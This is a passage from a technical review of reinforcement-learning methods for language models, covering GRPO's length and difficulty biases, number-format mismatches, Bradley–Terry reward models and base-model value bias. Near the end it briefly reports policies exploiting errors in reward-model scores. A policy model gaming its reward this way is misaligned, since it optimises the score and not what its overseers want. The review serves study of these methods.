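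Liu and colleagues argued that the length term confounds this reading, because it can make wrong answers longer without any improvement in reasoning. Two teams had reproduced the growth with PPO, which seemed to rule out a cause specific to GRPO, but their code was among the five implementations with the length term, so their replications did not remove the confound.

Liu and colleagues also trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model that had received extra pretraining on mathematics. With GRPO, its accuracy and response length rose together, which a researcher could easily take as a sign of long reasoning emerging in a new model family. Dr. GRPO curbed the growth in length.

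Liu and colleagues also questioned whether the self-checking was new. DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, already produced phrases such as "Aha" and "wait" when given mathematics questions, though R1-Zero produced them more often. The researchers also sampled 100 responses per question and compared those with and without self-reflection. In nearly half the cases, the reflective responses were no more accurate.

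However, the length term probably does not explain all of R1-Zero's growth. In the same study, correct answers averaged about 620 characters for the base model and 4,970 for R1-Zero, while incorrect answers went from about 1,040 to 8,210, so both grew roughly eightfold. The length term favours shorter correct answers, so something else must have lengthened them, either useful reasoning or a habit that spread from the wrong answers. Liu and colleagues suggest that wrong answers are longer simply because harder questions need more reasoning and also produce more mistakes.

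### Token-level averaging and later tests

*DAPO* appeared four days before the paper by Liu and colleagues and identified the same averaging as a problem. It focused on long reasoning, where per-response averaging reduces how much the model learns from a good long solution and fails to penalize gibberish and repetition in a bad one. *DAPO* instead adds up the losses of all tokens in the group and divides by the group's total number of tokens. In the example of the two wrong answers, the divisor is 1,100 for both, so every token receives the same penalty of about 0.0009.

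Adding this change to a run that already included several others raised the AIME score from 41% to 42%, a small gain on a 30-question exam. The stronger reason *DAPO* gives for keeping it is that training became more stable and response length grew more steadily. *DAPO* kept the division by the group's standard deviation, so it addressed only one of the two biases.

Token-level averaging also leaves some length bias. It divides the loss by the total number of tokens in the group of responses to a question, so each token counts for less on questions that draw long answers. Dividing by the total for a whole batch removes this difference between questions, but the divisor still changes from one update to the next.

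A fixed divisor also has a drawback. *ΔL Normalization* argues that GRPO, DAPO and Dr. GRPO all either bias the update or leave it noisy, because response lengths vary so much during training. It derives an estimator designed to have the least noise among unbiased ones. Dividing by length may therefore have helped by accident, since it stops a few very long responses from dominating an update.

Mu and colleagues tested whether the bias had distorted their own results. They had trained one model only on its correct answers and another only on its wrong ones, a design that is especially exposed to the length term: GRPO should shorten the responses of the first model and lengthen those of the second. They found that limiting responses to 8,192 tokens hurt the model trained on wrong answers more. With the length bias removed, the pattern remained:

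| Training data | AIME 2024, GRPO | Loss from the token limit | AIME 2024, bias removed | Loss from the token limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers only | 34.95 | 5.26 | 33.18 | 4.90 |
| Correct answers only | 34.01 | 3.75 | 33.65 | 3.70 |

The correction reduced the first model's loss only slightly, so the bias explains little of the difference between the two. It reversed their order on the unrestricted AIME, but the gap there was under one point both before and after the correction. Mu and colleagues' broader conclusion, that training on wrong answers alone can rival ordinary training, does not depend on that order.

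Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, tested whether longer responses are better. They trained models with per-response averaging, token-level averaging and three explicit length penalties of varying strength. Accuracy often rose with average length up to a point, then levelled off or fell. For Qwen3-4B-Base, the best setting with a length penalty scored 24.7% on the 2024 AIME with about 6,600 tokens per response, while token-level averaging without a penalty scored 19.5% with more than 12,000. For Qwen3-1.7B, however, training without a penalty matched or slightly beat the best penalised setting. The Qwen3-4B-Base result shows that long, inefficient responses can appear even without per-response averaging.

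They then sampled many answers per problem and checked whether the most common one was correct. It was correct more often as responses grew longer, even where the accuracy of single answers had stalled or dropped, but individual answers also differed from it more often. Length can therefore grow alongside a real gain in ability while the average response gets worse, so it is a poor measure of reasoning even when no bias in the loss inflates it.

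### Current library defaults

The main libraries have largely dropped per-response averaging. TRL's default loss divides by the total number of tokens, and Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* documentation cites Liu and colleagues' finding as the reason for departing from the original formula. verl also defaults to a token-level mean, and its *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)* page warns that the original averaging may be unstable for long reasoning. EasyDeL, another training library, defaults to DAPO's loss.

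The division by the group's standard deviation has lasted longer. It remains TRL's default, although the documentation warns of the difficulty bias and explains how to switch the division off. One practical reason to keep it is that, without it, the size of each update depends directly on the scale of the rewards. Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch is a compromise. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* reports that *Tricks or Traps?*, a 2025 study of such choices, found that combining this with token-level averaging consistently outperformed both GRPO and DAPO.

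| Version | Divides the token losses by | Divides the advantages by |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, 2024 | each response's length | the group's standard deviation |
| DAPO | total tokens in the group | the group's standard deviation |
| Dr. GRPO | a constant | nothing |
| *Tricks or Traps?* | total tokens | the batch's standard deviation |
| TRL default | total tokens | the group's standard deviation |

Research papers vary more. In May 2026, *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) still gave the GRPO objective with both divisions, while *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) used DAPO's version as its default. Newer algorithms can also bring back the old average. SAPO, a method from the Qwen team, replaces hard clipping with gradual clipping but divides by response length in the formula Hugging Face documents. According to swift's *Loss Types* page, it normalises in the same way as GRPO, so a user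 who selects SAPO for its clipping also gets the division by length.

### BF16, a number format from pretraining

The number format is a second pretraining choice carried into reinforcement learning, and its origin is much better documented. Computers store a model's numbers with limited precision, and two common formats use 16 bits each. FP16 uses 5 bits for the range of values it can represent and 10 for precision. BF16, which Google introduced, uses 8 for range and 7 for precision. After 1, the next number that can be stored is about 1.001 in FP16 and 1.008 in BF16.

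BF16 suits pretraining because it doesn't round very small gradients to zero. With FP16, developers have to multiply the loss by a large factor before computing gradients and divide the gradients by the same factor afterwards, which requires coordination across machines. BF16 doesn't need this scaling, and it became the standard.

In reinforcement learning, one program usually generates the responses and another computes the updates. The two programs use the same model but round differently. Over a long response the small discrepancies accumulate, so the second program computes updates from probabilities that differ from the ones that produced the text. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, measured this gap over whole responses and found it about 24 times smaller with FP16 than with BF16. BF16's wide range matters less at this stage, since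 pretraining has already settled the scale of the model's numbers.

To see whether the gap affected training, they selected 1,460 mathematics questions that a 1.5-billion-parameter model already answered correctly between 20% and 80% of the time. A sound algorithm should be able to bring accuracy on these questions close to 100%. With BF16, a Dr. GRPO-style baseline peaked at 73% in one library and 84% in another, then collapsed. The only correction to GRPO that stayed stable in BF16 reached 95%, while a simple policy gradient in FP16 reached 99%. Generating responses in 32-bit precision while still training in BF16 also prevented the collapse, which supports the explanation, but it made generation almost three times slower.

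FP16 also helped with a 14-billion-parameter model and with a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token. Qi and colleagues note that FP16's narrow range could cause problems in extremely large models, and they do not claim it is the best format everywhere.

With FP16, the differences between the algorithms they tested almost disappeared. The original GRPO scored slightly lower than the others on the 2024 AIME and slightly higher on the 2025 one. Some algorithms may therefore have appeared better than others in BF16 because they tolerated rounding errors better. Nohara and colleagues adopted FP16 for all their experiments. When a separate program generates the responses, TRL instead reweights the updates by default to compensate for the mismatch.

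## The paired-comparison formula behind reward models

In the mathematics experiments above, a program could check each final answer and assign a reward. Most requests have no answer that a program can check, so developers rely on a reward model. They use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula devised for comparing chess players and foods, to turn human choices between pairs of responses into the reward model's scores. Those earlier comparisons involved a small number of items, each paired with the others many times.

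### Sensations, chess players and roast pork

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a way to measure sensations that have no physical scale. *Paired Comparisons* (Bradley, 1982) explains that Thurstone assumed an item produces a slightly different sensation each time, varying around a fixed average in a normal distribution (a bell curve). A person comparing two items reports which sensation is stronger, and the share of comparisons each item wins shows how far apart the two averages are.

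The mathematician Ernst Zermelo worked on chess tournaments in which some pairs of players met more often than others, so that counting wins would be unfair. Zermelo (1929), in *Die Berechnung der Turnier-Ergebnisse als ein Maximumproblem der Wahrscheinlichkeitsrechnung*, gave each player a positive strength π and assumed that

P(i beats j) = πᵢ ÷ (πᵢ + πⱼ)

A player with twice the opponent's strength should win two games in three. Zermelo then found the strengths that made the actual results most probable, using the New York tournament of 1924 as an example. His paper had little immediate influence. Glickman, in *Introductory note to 1928*, points out that the statisticians who arrived at the same formula in the 1950s did not cite it, nor did Arpad Elo, whose chess ratings have the same basis.

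Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their version in 1952, in *Rank Analysis of Incomplete Block Designs*. Bradley recalled that his interest came from sensory testing, where people judge tastes, smells or colours and find it easier to judge a few samples at a time because their senses tire. Alignment papers often get the 1952 paper's purpose wrong. *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes it as rating chess players, which was the origin of Zermelo's formula, and Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, describe it as ranking sports teams.

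The 1952 paper included a small example with roast pork from pigs raised on three diets. Two tasters each compared every pair of diets five times, and the table shows how often they preferred each diet.

| Diet | Taster 1 | Taster 2 | Both tasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 8 of 20 |
| 2 | 7 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 12 of 20 |
| 3 | 7 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 10 of 20 |

Diet appears to make little difference in the pooled results only because the tasters disagreed. A test that Bradley describes for such disagreement gives a chi-square value of about 8.5 with two degrees of freedom on the pork data, so tasters with identical preferences would disagree at least this much only about 1.4% of the time. Developers of reward models usually pool the choices of many annotators without recording in the training data who made each one, so they can't run such a test on that data.

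### From comparisons to a training loss

Reward models use the same formula with each strength written as the exponential of a score, π = eʳ. The probability then depends only on the difference between two scores:

P(i preferred to j) = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ), where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities.

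Where Zermelo had a table of strengths, a reward model has a neural network, built from a language model, that reads a prompt and a response and outputs r. Training looks for the network parameters that make the annotators' choices most probable. The probability of all the choices together is a product, and taking its negative logarithm turns it into a sum with one term per comparison:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

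The loss is 0.13 when the chosen response scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, 0.69 when the scores are equal, and 2.13 when the chosen response scores 2 points lower. Training therefore makes large corrections to pairs the model ranks in the wrong order and small ones to pairs it already ranks correctly by a wide margin.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used this loss to train agents on Atari games and simulated robots. People watched two clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the one they preferred. A clip's score was the sum of its predicted rewards. Christiano and colleagues justified the formula with an established model of human choice and compared it to Elo ratings.

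They also adapted the formula. People could call two clips equally good, which counted as half a win for each, or say they could not compare them, which removed the pair from the data. They also assumed that 10% of answers were random, because people make some mistakes even when the better clip is obvious. This assumption keeps the predicted probability of any choice between 5% and 95%.

The standard loss for language models, as Lambert gives it, has no term for ties and no allowance for random answers, which makes it more sensitive to annotators' mistakes. If an annotator clicks on the wrong response in a pair that the model scores 10 points apart, the standard loss for that pair is 10. With the 2017 allowance, it would be about 3.

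The formula is still the usual choice. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) calls it the default objective for reward modelling with pairwise data, and *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes it as part of the standard recipe. Direct Preference Optimization also uses the formula, but without a separate reward model.

### What the formula assumes

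Applied to responses, the formula makes four assumptions:

1. One score per item. A single number captures everything that matters about a response, so a safe but unhelpful answer and a helpful but risky one differ only in amount.
2. One shared scale. All annotators judge by the same underlying scores, and their choices differ only through noise.
3. Consistent orderings. Odds must multiply. If people prefer A to B by 2 to 1 and B to C by 3 to 1, they must prefer A to C by 6 to 1. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, show that the whole formula follows from this condition.
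4. Independent noise. An error in one comparison has no bearing on the next, and errors are equally likely for every pair with the same score difference. *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that some responses are harder to judge than others, and that common practice leaves this out.

The exact shape of the curve matters much less. Thurstone's model uses a normal distribution and Bradley and Terry's uses a logistic one, but Hamilton and colleagues note that the two usually fit data almost equally well. Replacing one with the other would therefore not resolve most objections to the formula.

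Bradley could test these assumptions on food data by checking whether a model with a separate win rate for every pair fitted much better. In one taste test, with 372 comparisons among four versions of a product, that model did not fit much better. He reported that the formula usually fits such data well and that, when it fails, one item often has a characteristic the others lack. A refusal among ordinary answers could plausibly be such an item.

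### Few players with many games, and many responses with one

In AI, the closest parallel to chess is Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models without a fixed answer key, with each model as a player. The data that Sun and colleagues cite cover 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. But the plain formula doesn't allow for ties, which are common on the site. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, found that older extensions that handle ties still gave errors above 10% on them, and that a more flexible version reduced those errors about a hundredfold.

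In RLHF, the player is a single response to a single prompt, and it typically appears in only one comparison. A dataset with N responses therefore has about N/2 comparisons, but estimating N separate scores from random pairings takes at least on the order of N log N. With one comparison per response, separate scores would also be useless, because the best fit would put each winner infinitely far ahead of the loser. Reward models avoid these problems by predicting scores from the text, so a comparison between two responses also affects the scores of similar ones. The sparse data also rule out Bradley's test of fit, which needs several judgements of the same pair.

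The source of the randomness also differs. In chess, the same two players can meet ten times and each win some games. In RLHF, much of the variation comes from which annotator sees the pair. If 67% of choices favour one response, every annotator may be slightly unsure, or two thirds may firmly disagree with the rest, and the formula assigns the same scores in both cases.

### A strong minority and a cycle

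Suppose that two thirds of annotators are better off with response A by 1 unit, one third are better off with response B by 5 units, and everyone reliably chooses what is better for them. A wins two thirds of the comparisons. The formula needs σ(r_A − r_B) = 2/3, which gives A a lead of ln 2, or about 0.69. But the average benefit of A over B is

(2/3 × 1) − (1/3 × 5) = −1

so B is better by 1 unit on average. Raising the minority's stake from 5 units to 500 would not change the scores, because each annotator reports only a choice. Some information about strength can come through if people choose less reliably when they care less. If each group's choices followed the formula with its own benefits as scores, the majority would choose A only 73% of the time and the minority would almost always choose B. A's share would then fall to 49%, and B would narrowly come out ahead.

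The second example has three responses. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two thirds of the time. This can happen even if every annotator is consistent, for example when three equal groups hold the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Each response wins two thirds of its comparisons with one rival and one third with the other, so if every pair is compared equally often, each wins half overall. Zermelo proved that under this condition the formula ranks items by their total wins. It therefore gives all three responses the same score and predicts 50% for every pair, although the true figure is 67%. Equal scores are reasonable for ranking all three, since no response is better placed than the others, but they are a poor guide to choosing between A and B alone, because two thirds of annotators prefer A.

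### The Borda count result

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what the formula does in general when annotators differ in ways that don't appear in the reward model's input. "Hidden context" is their term for anything that affects a choice but is missing from that input, such as the annotator's identity, income or instructions.

They proved that standard training then ranks responses by their Borda count, the average probability that a response wins against the alternatives. The name comes from a voting rule in which voters rank the candidates and higher places earn more points. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs and a model that can assign any score to any response, so it describes the ranking that training would approach under ideal conditions.

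Under this rule, a response's rank can depend on which other responses it is compared with. Suppose three out of five annotators rank the responses A-B-C and the other two rank them B-C-A. A beats B 60% of the time, so A scores higher when they are the only two responses. Adding C moves B ahead of A, even though everyone prefers B to C. B now wins 70% of its comparisons on average, while A wins 60%.

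Annotators may have a reason to misreport their preferences. In the same example, if the majority falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40% and A would come first. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators could influence a reward model in this way.

They also found that the ranking matches average benefit if the hidden differences act like random noise with the same distribution for every response, but may not if some responses divide people more than others. In their example, a company trains a college admissions assistant on feedback from mostly wealthy students, who would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. The assistant learns to leave the grant out, which is slightly more convenient for the majority but a large loss for the minority. No algorithm can reliably prevent this using comparisons alone, because people can make the same choices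 with different strengths of preference. However, giving little weight to extreme preferences can be an advantage, since a system that served whoever felt most strongly could be dangerous.

Their alternative, distributional preference learning, has the reward model output a range of possible scores for each response. One version outputs an average and a spread, and its loss divides the difference between two responses' averages by their combined spread, much as in Thurstone's model with unequal variances. The other assigns probabilities to a set of fixed score levels. If the spread is wide, hidden context probably affects how people judge the response.

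Siththaranjan and colleagues tested both versions on a public dataset from Anthropic in which annotators chose the more helpful response in half of the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half. The researchers then gave each reward model pairs of responses to jailbreaks, prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, and counted how often it scored the harmful response above the safe one. For the risk-averse rows in the table, they rated each response by the 1st percentile of its range of scores.

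| Reward model | Training data | Preferred the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Average and spread | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Average and spread, risk-averse | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed levels | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed levels, risk-averse | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

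Without risk aversion, the new models preferred harmful responses more often than the standard model did. The improvement came from using the spread to penalise responses that were good by one standard and bad by the other. The experiment did not train a policy with the reward models. When developers know which instruction each annotator received, they can train separate models for helpfulness and harmlessness and choose how to combine them, so the distributional method is most useful when nobody recorded the instructions.

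### Whether the right order is enough

Sun and colleagues asked when the formula is justified for sparse comparisons. They proved that a neural network trained with it on enough comparisons recovers the differences between the true scores, provided that similar responses have similar true scores and few comparisons are between responses of very different quality. The proof also assumes that each response has a true score and that annotators deviate from it only by random noise. It therefore answers the objection about sparse data but not the one about hidden context.

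They then argued that developers may not need accurate score differences. If a system generates many responses and keeps the one with the highest reward, any reward model that ranks them correctly will select the same one. Developers can learn an order with either the Bradley–Terry loss or an ordinary classifier. Their classifier takes each response separately, learns to predict whether it won or lost its comparison, and uses the resulting log-odds of winning as the reward.

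Sun and colleagues compared the classifier with the Bradley–Terry model in more than 12,000 runs, using six language models and two datasets. They simulated human annotators by adding errors to the judgments of existing reward models, then had each new reward model select the best of 500 responses. The classifier generally did better, and its performance fell less as the share of wrong labels grew, but the Bradley–Terry model did better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong. The simulated errors followed the Bradley–Terry formula, so a mismatch with the data does not explain that model's weaker overall result. Because the simulated annotators shared one set of scores, the experiment could not show how either approach handles real disagreement.

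Reinforcement learning also depends on the gaps between a reward model's scores, as well as their order, because it weighs the average reward against the KL penalty. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes three responses that fit the formula perfectly, with scores of 0, ln 2 and ln 9. Suppose the penalty leaves a choice between two policies. One always gives the middle response, for an average reward of 0.69. The other gives the best response a third of the time and the worst one otherwise, for an average of 0.73, but people would prefer its response to the first policy's only 49.5% of the time. Even a perfectly fitted reward model can therefore give a higher average reward to the policy that people prefer less often.

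### Alternatives and the case for keeping the formula

Many proposed changes keep the formula and adjust the training around it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists a minimum gap between the two scores, a penalty for length, and separate scores for qualities such as helpfulness, safety and accuracy. Of these, only separate scores relax the assumption that one number is enough, and developers still have to decide how to combine the scores.

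In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested several losses that treat the gap between chosen and rejected responses differently, and the plain Bradley–Terry loss consistently did best. Their larger model, trained on about 80,000 carefully selected pairs, ranked first on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. These results are good evidence against changing the loss without a specific reason. They are weaker evidence that the loss's assumptions hold for people, because nearly three quarters of the pairs in the final dataset were labelled by another reward model, which scores responses on a single scale.

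Other alternatives change what the model learns. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* replaces individual scores with a model that compares two responses directly and can represent cyclic preferences. It then seeks a policy whose responses people would prefer to those of any rival policy at least half the time. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) treats the reward as a probability distribution, as Siththaranjan and colleagues did, and shows that its framework reduces to the Bradley–Terry model under particular assumptions about that distribution. Developers can relax those assumptions and keep the framework. For problems with a right answer, some teams train a model to predict correctness instead of preference, though Lambert describes this as a niche method.

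Lambert defends the formula as a useful approximation that often works well in RLHF. It is simple to implement, and the policies developers train with it produce responses that people prefer. Any reward model, whatever its formula, also has to settle conflicts between annotators somehow, because reinforcement learning needs a single number for each response. Averaging the benefits to annotators would require knowing how strongly each person feels, which a choice between two responses does not reveal. Asking for ratings would raise the problem of whether one person's 5 means the same as another's.

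## Base model, single training pass and last-token score in reward models

The Bradley–Terry loss fits scores to comparisons, but it does not specify which network produces the scores, how long to train it or where in the text to read the score. Developers usually start from an existing language model, train it for one pass over the comparisons and read the score at the last token, for reasons such as convenience and a shortage of labels. The choice of starting model also affects which values the reward model scores more highly.

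### Turning a language model into a scorer

A language model converts each input token into a vector, a list of numbers that also reflects the tokens before it. Its output layer turns that vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary (about 128,000 tokens in Llama 3 and 256,000 in Gemma), and those scores become the probabilities of the next token. To make a reward model, developers replace the output layer with a much smaller one that produces a single number, then train the network on comparisons between responses.

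In Hugging Face's reproduction of OpenAI's 2020 work on summarisation, the reward model's new layer started with random weights, while all the other parameters came from a model already trained to write summaries. The network produced a number at every token, but the code kept only the one at the end-of-text token, which marks the end of the response. Training never corrected the other numbers, so they were not valid scores. One summary, for example, had −4.87 at its first token and 0.65 at its end-of-text token, so its score was 0.65. A response without that token had no defined reward, so the code gave it a fixed score of −1.

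### How developers choose the base model

OpenAI started its InstructGPT reward model from a version of GPT-3 that it had already trained on public language datasets. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, this was "mostly for historical reasons", and other starting models gave similar results. OpenAI chose a 6-billion-parameter reward model over a 175-billion-parameter one, which could reach a lower validation loss (the loss on comparisons held out from training) but needed far more computation and was less stable in training. The instability made the larger model a worse starting point for PPO's value function.

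In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) found that half of the top 30 entries on RewardBench in December 2024 were built on Llama 3 models. They trained reward models from 40 base models of up to about 10 billion parameters. Replacing Llama 3 with the best model of similar size improved RewardBench performance by 3% to 14%.

A reward model's higher benchmark score does not guarantee a better policy. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) ran PPO on one policy with 17 different reward models. Results dropped significantly when the reward model and the policy came from different model lineages, even if the reward model had a high benchmark score. This gives some experimental support to the common practice of training the reward model from the same starting model as the policy.

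### The first search over every token

These studies measured accuracy. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, looked instead at what reward models score highly. They had each of ten open reward models score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" This exhaustive search finds the highest- and lowest-scoring one-token answers without sampling.

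One developer trained two of the models on the same preference data. The one built on Gemma gave its highest score to "LOVE", and the one built on Llama to "freedom". Both gave very low scores to some words for minority groups, and Christian and colleagues thought the preference data was probably the cause.

The statistical evidence for an effect of the base model was weaker. On its own, the base model explained about 27% of the variation in how similarly two reward models ranked tokens. But when the analysis also included the models' places on the RewardBench leaderboard, the base model explained little more and was not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

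The search also showed that the models tended to score common English words above rare ones. For the question about the *worst* thing ever, this held in eight of the ten models even after controlling for how positive or negative each word was. A language model should give common words a higher probability, but there is no obvious reason for a reward model to score them higher. The researchers suggested that the tendency carried over from pretraining.

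### Agency and communion in ten reward models

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested the base model's influence directly in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They used the same ten reward models, four built on Gemma 2 and six on Llama 3, and expanded the questions to 54 prompts. They asked for the best thing in half the prompts and the worst in the other half, with variations such as "of all time" or "in a single word".

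To measure values, the researchers used word lists that psychologists had compiled and validated. One list covers agency, the pursuit of individual goals, with words such as "success" and "freedom". Another covers communion, the forming and keeping of relationships, with words such as "love" and "family". Scoring every token for every prompt would have taken too much computation, so in this test the models scored only nouns from the lists. The researchers searched the full vocabulary in other parts of the study.

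When the prompt asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing, as expected if the rankings reflect value and not just familiarity with certain words. The effect sizes were 0.40 to 0.43, measured by Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread within the groups. If both groups follow bell curves, a *d* of 0.4 means that a random member of the higher group scores above a random member of the lower group about 61% of the time.

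Among the ten highest-scoring tokens, Gemma-based models averaged 5 communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words. Both groups had more communion words than agency words, but the gap was larger in the Gemma-based models.

A second set of word lists, covering five moral concerns, gave less consistent results. Words about care followed the same pattern as communion words, ranking higher in Gemma-based models when the question asked for the best thing and lower when it asked for the worst. Words about authority ranked higher in Llama-based models for both questions, which is hard to interpret as a preference for authority.

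This comparison can't isolate the effect of the base model, because the models also differed in size and their developers used different data and methods. Three of the four Gemma-based models had 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama-based ones had more than 8 billion.

### Tracing the difference to the base models

If the bias came from the base models, it should appear in their word probabilities. Christian and colleagues checked 82 nouns that were single tokens in both Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. The versions that were only pretrained and the instruction-tuned versions, which were also trained to answer requests, both showed the same pattern as the reward models.

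The researchers then compared the two language models across the whole vocabulary by treating the difference between them as a reward. Under RLHF's KL penalty, the best possible policy makes each response more or less likely according to its reward. Working backwards, if one model gives a token probability p and another gives it q, the reward that would turn the first model into the second is

reward = β × log(q ÷ p) + a constant

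Here β is the strength of the KL penalty. Tokens that neither model would produce dominate the raw formula. A token whose probability rises from one in a trillion to one in a billion gets a log ratio of 6.9, while one that rises from 10% to 30% gets 1.1. The researchers therefore multiplied the log ratio by the average of p and q, which gives the second token a score of 0.22 and the first almost zero.

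They validated this measure by training a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "duty" and "obedience". The measure recovered all ten. When applied to the change from Gemma to Llama, it gave "Freedom" the highest score of any token and "Love" the lowest, apart from a formatting symbol. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters. The gap generally grew with model size.

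### Training on identical data

The strongest evidence comes from reward models that Christian and colleagues trained themselves. They started from the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B and used identical settings for both, with the Bradley–Terry loss and two passes over the data. They trained one pair of models on about 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork dataset and others on between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons from Unified Feedback. They saved each model every 1,000 steps and searched its full vocabulary.

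With the Skywork data, the gap between the two models was widest at the start and narrowed over the first four checkpoints. The Gemma-based model's scores rose for agency words such as "choice", and the Llama-based model's scores rose for communion words such as "families". The rankings settled about a third of the way through training, with a gap remaining. The amount of data mattered, but its source made little difference.

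| Base models | Comparisons used | Agency–communion gap after training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama and Gemma | 77,000 | narrower than at the start, but still open |
| Llama and Gemma | 106,000 | largely reduced |
| Qwen against Llama or Gemma | 106,000 | still open |
| Llama and Gemma, with an added constraint | more than 630,000 | still large |

It therefore took roughly 100,000 comparisons to shrink the gap between Llama and Gemma. The Skywork dataset and the set of 92,858 comparisons in the summarisation work are both smaller than that. Qwen's reward model favoured communion even more than Gemma's did, and more training did not bring it closer to the others. This result, which Christian and colleagues call exploratory, suggests that no single amount of data works for every base model.

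The models in the last row come from *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2024). The method keeps the original output layer alongside the new one and trains the model to remain able to generate text. That constraint may also have preserved the base model's values, so the result does not show that ordinary training on 630,000 comparisons would leave a large gap.

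The controlled runs also used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. Training every parameter might have moved the models further from their starting points. But both models had the same data and settings, so the remaining difference must come from their base models.

### What one-word answers can show

One-word answers make an exhaustive search possible and remove differences in length, style and accuracy that would complicate a comparison of longer responses. The results from these answers are good evidence that the base model still influences the scores after preference training.

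Results from the one-word test are much weaker evidence about how the scores rank ordinary responses. A response that debugs a program or explains a tax rule has little room to favour freedom over love, and its correctness may matter far more to the score. Preference datasets also consist mostly of longer responses, so a single word is an unusual input, and a reward model may rely more on what it learned in pretraining when scoring it. If so, the one-word test overstates the bias in normal use.

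Two other findings suggest that the influence isn't confined to single words. In the 2025 study, Christian and colleagues used an automated search to find high-scoring answers several tokens long, which showed similar patterns. Malik and colleagues had reward models score full responses from eight language models to 977 prompts. The reward models gave slightly higher scores to responses from their own base model or its close relatives, but this could reflect a familiar style as easily as shared values.

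The 2026 study did not train policies with its reward models. An experiment that trained such policies and compared their long responses to questions about careers or family conflicts would show whether users would notice the difference. The KL penalty would complicate the result because it keeps a policy close to its own base model, which also has biases.

### One pass through the data

Ziegler and colleagues trained their 2019 reward models for a single epoch, or one pass through the data. According to Hugging Face's reproduction, they did this to avoid overfitting a small number of human labels, about 5,000 for the descriptiveness task. Overfitting means learning the particular examples instead of a pattern that applies to new ones.

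The single-pass rule has some experimental support. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model for more epochs, the model quickly overfitted and its validation loss clearly worsened. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) reports overfitting after one or two epochs in models of 125 million to 3 billion parameters.

Other results were more favourable to longer training. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), accuracy on held-out comparisons did not fall significantly even after five epochs. Yang and colleagues found that validation loss levelled off during the second epoch with LoRA, though they used only one epoch when training all the parameters. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports that an ensemble, a group of separately trained reward models used together, needed at least three epochs per model to stop the policy from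 exploiting errors in the scores.

Some of this disagreement may arise because one study measured loss and another measured accuracy. Suppose a reward model ranks 70% of pairs correctly and its scores differ by 2 points in every pair, which gives an average Bradley–Terry loss of 0.73. If further training doubles every gap to 4 points, accuracy stays at 70% but the loss rises to 1.22, because it penalizes confident mistakes heavily. The extra training would do no harm if a developer used only the ranking, but in reinforcement learning the larger gaps would weaken the KL penalty relative to the reward unless the developer rescaled the scores.

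Malik and colleagues ran the broadest test, training 120 reward models, mostly with 7 or 8 billion parameters, for one, two or three epochs. Their datasets had 80,000 and 270,000 comparisons, far more than those for the 2019 tasks. They list the best model for each of 18 combinations of base model and data, and eight of these had trained for two epochs. Several models trained for more than one epoch also worked well in PPO. One epoch is therefore a reasonable starting point but not a general rule.

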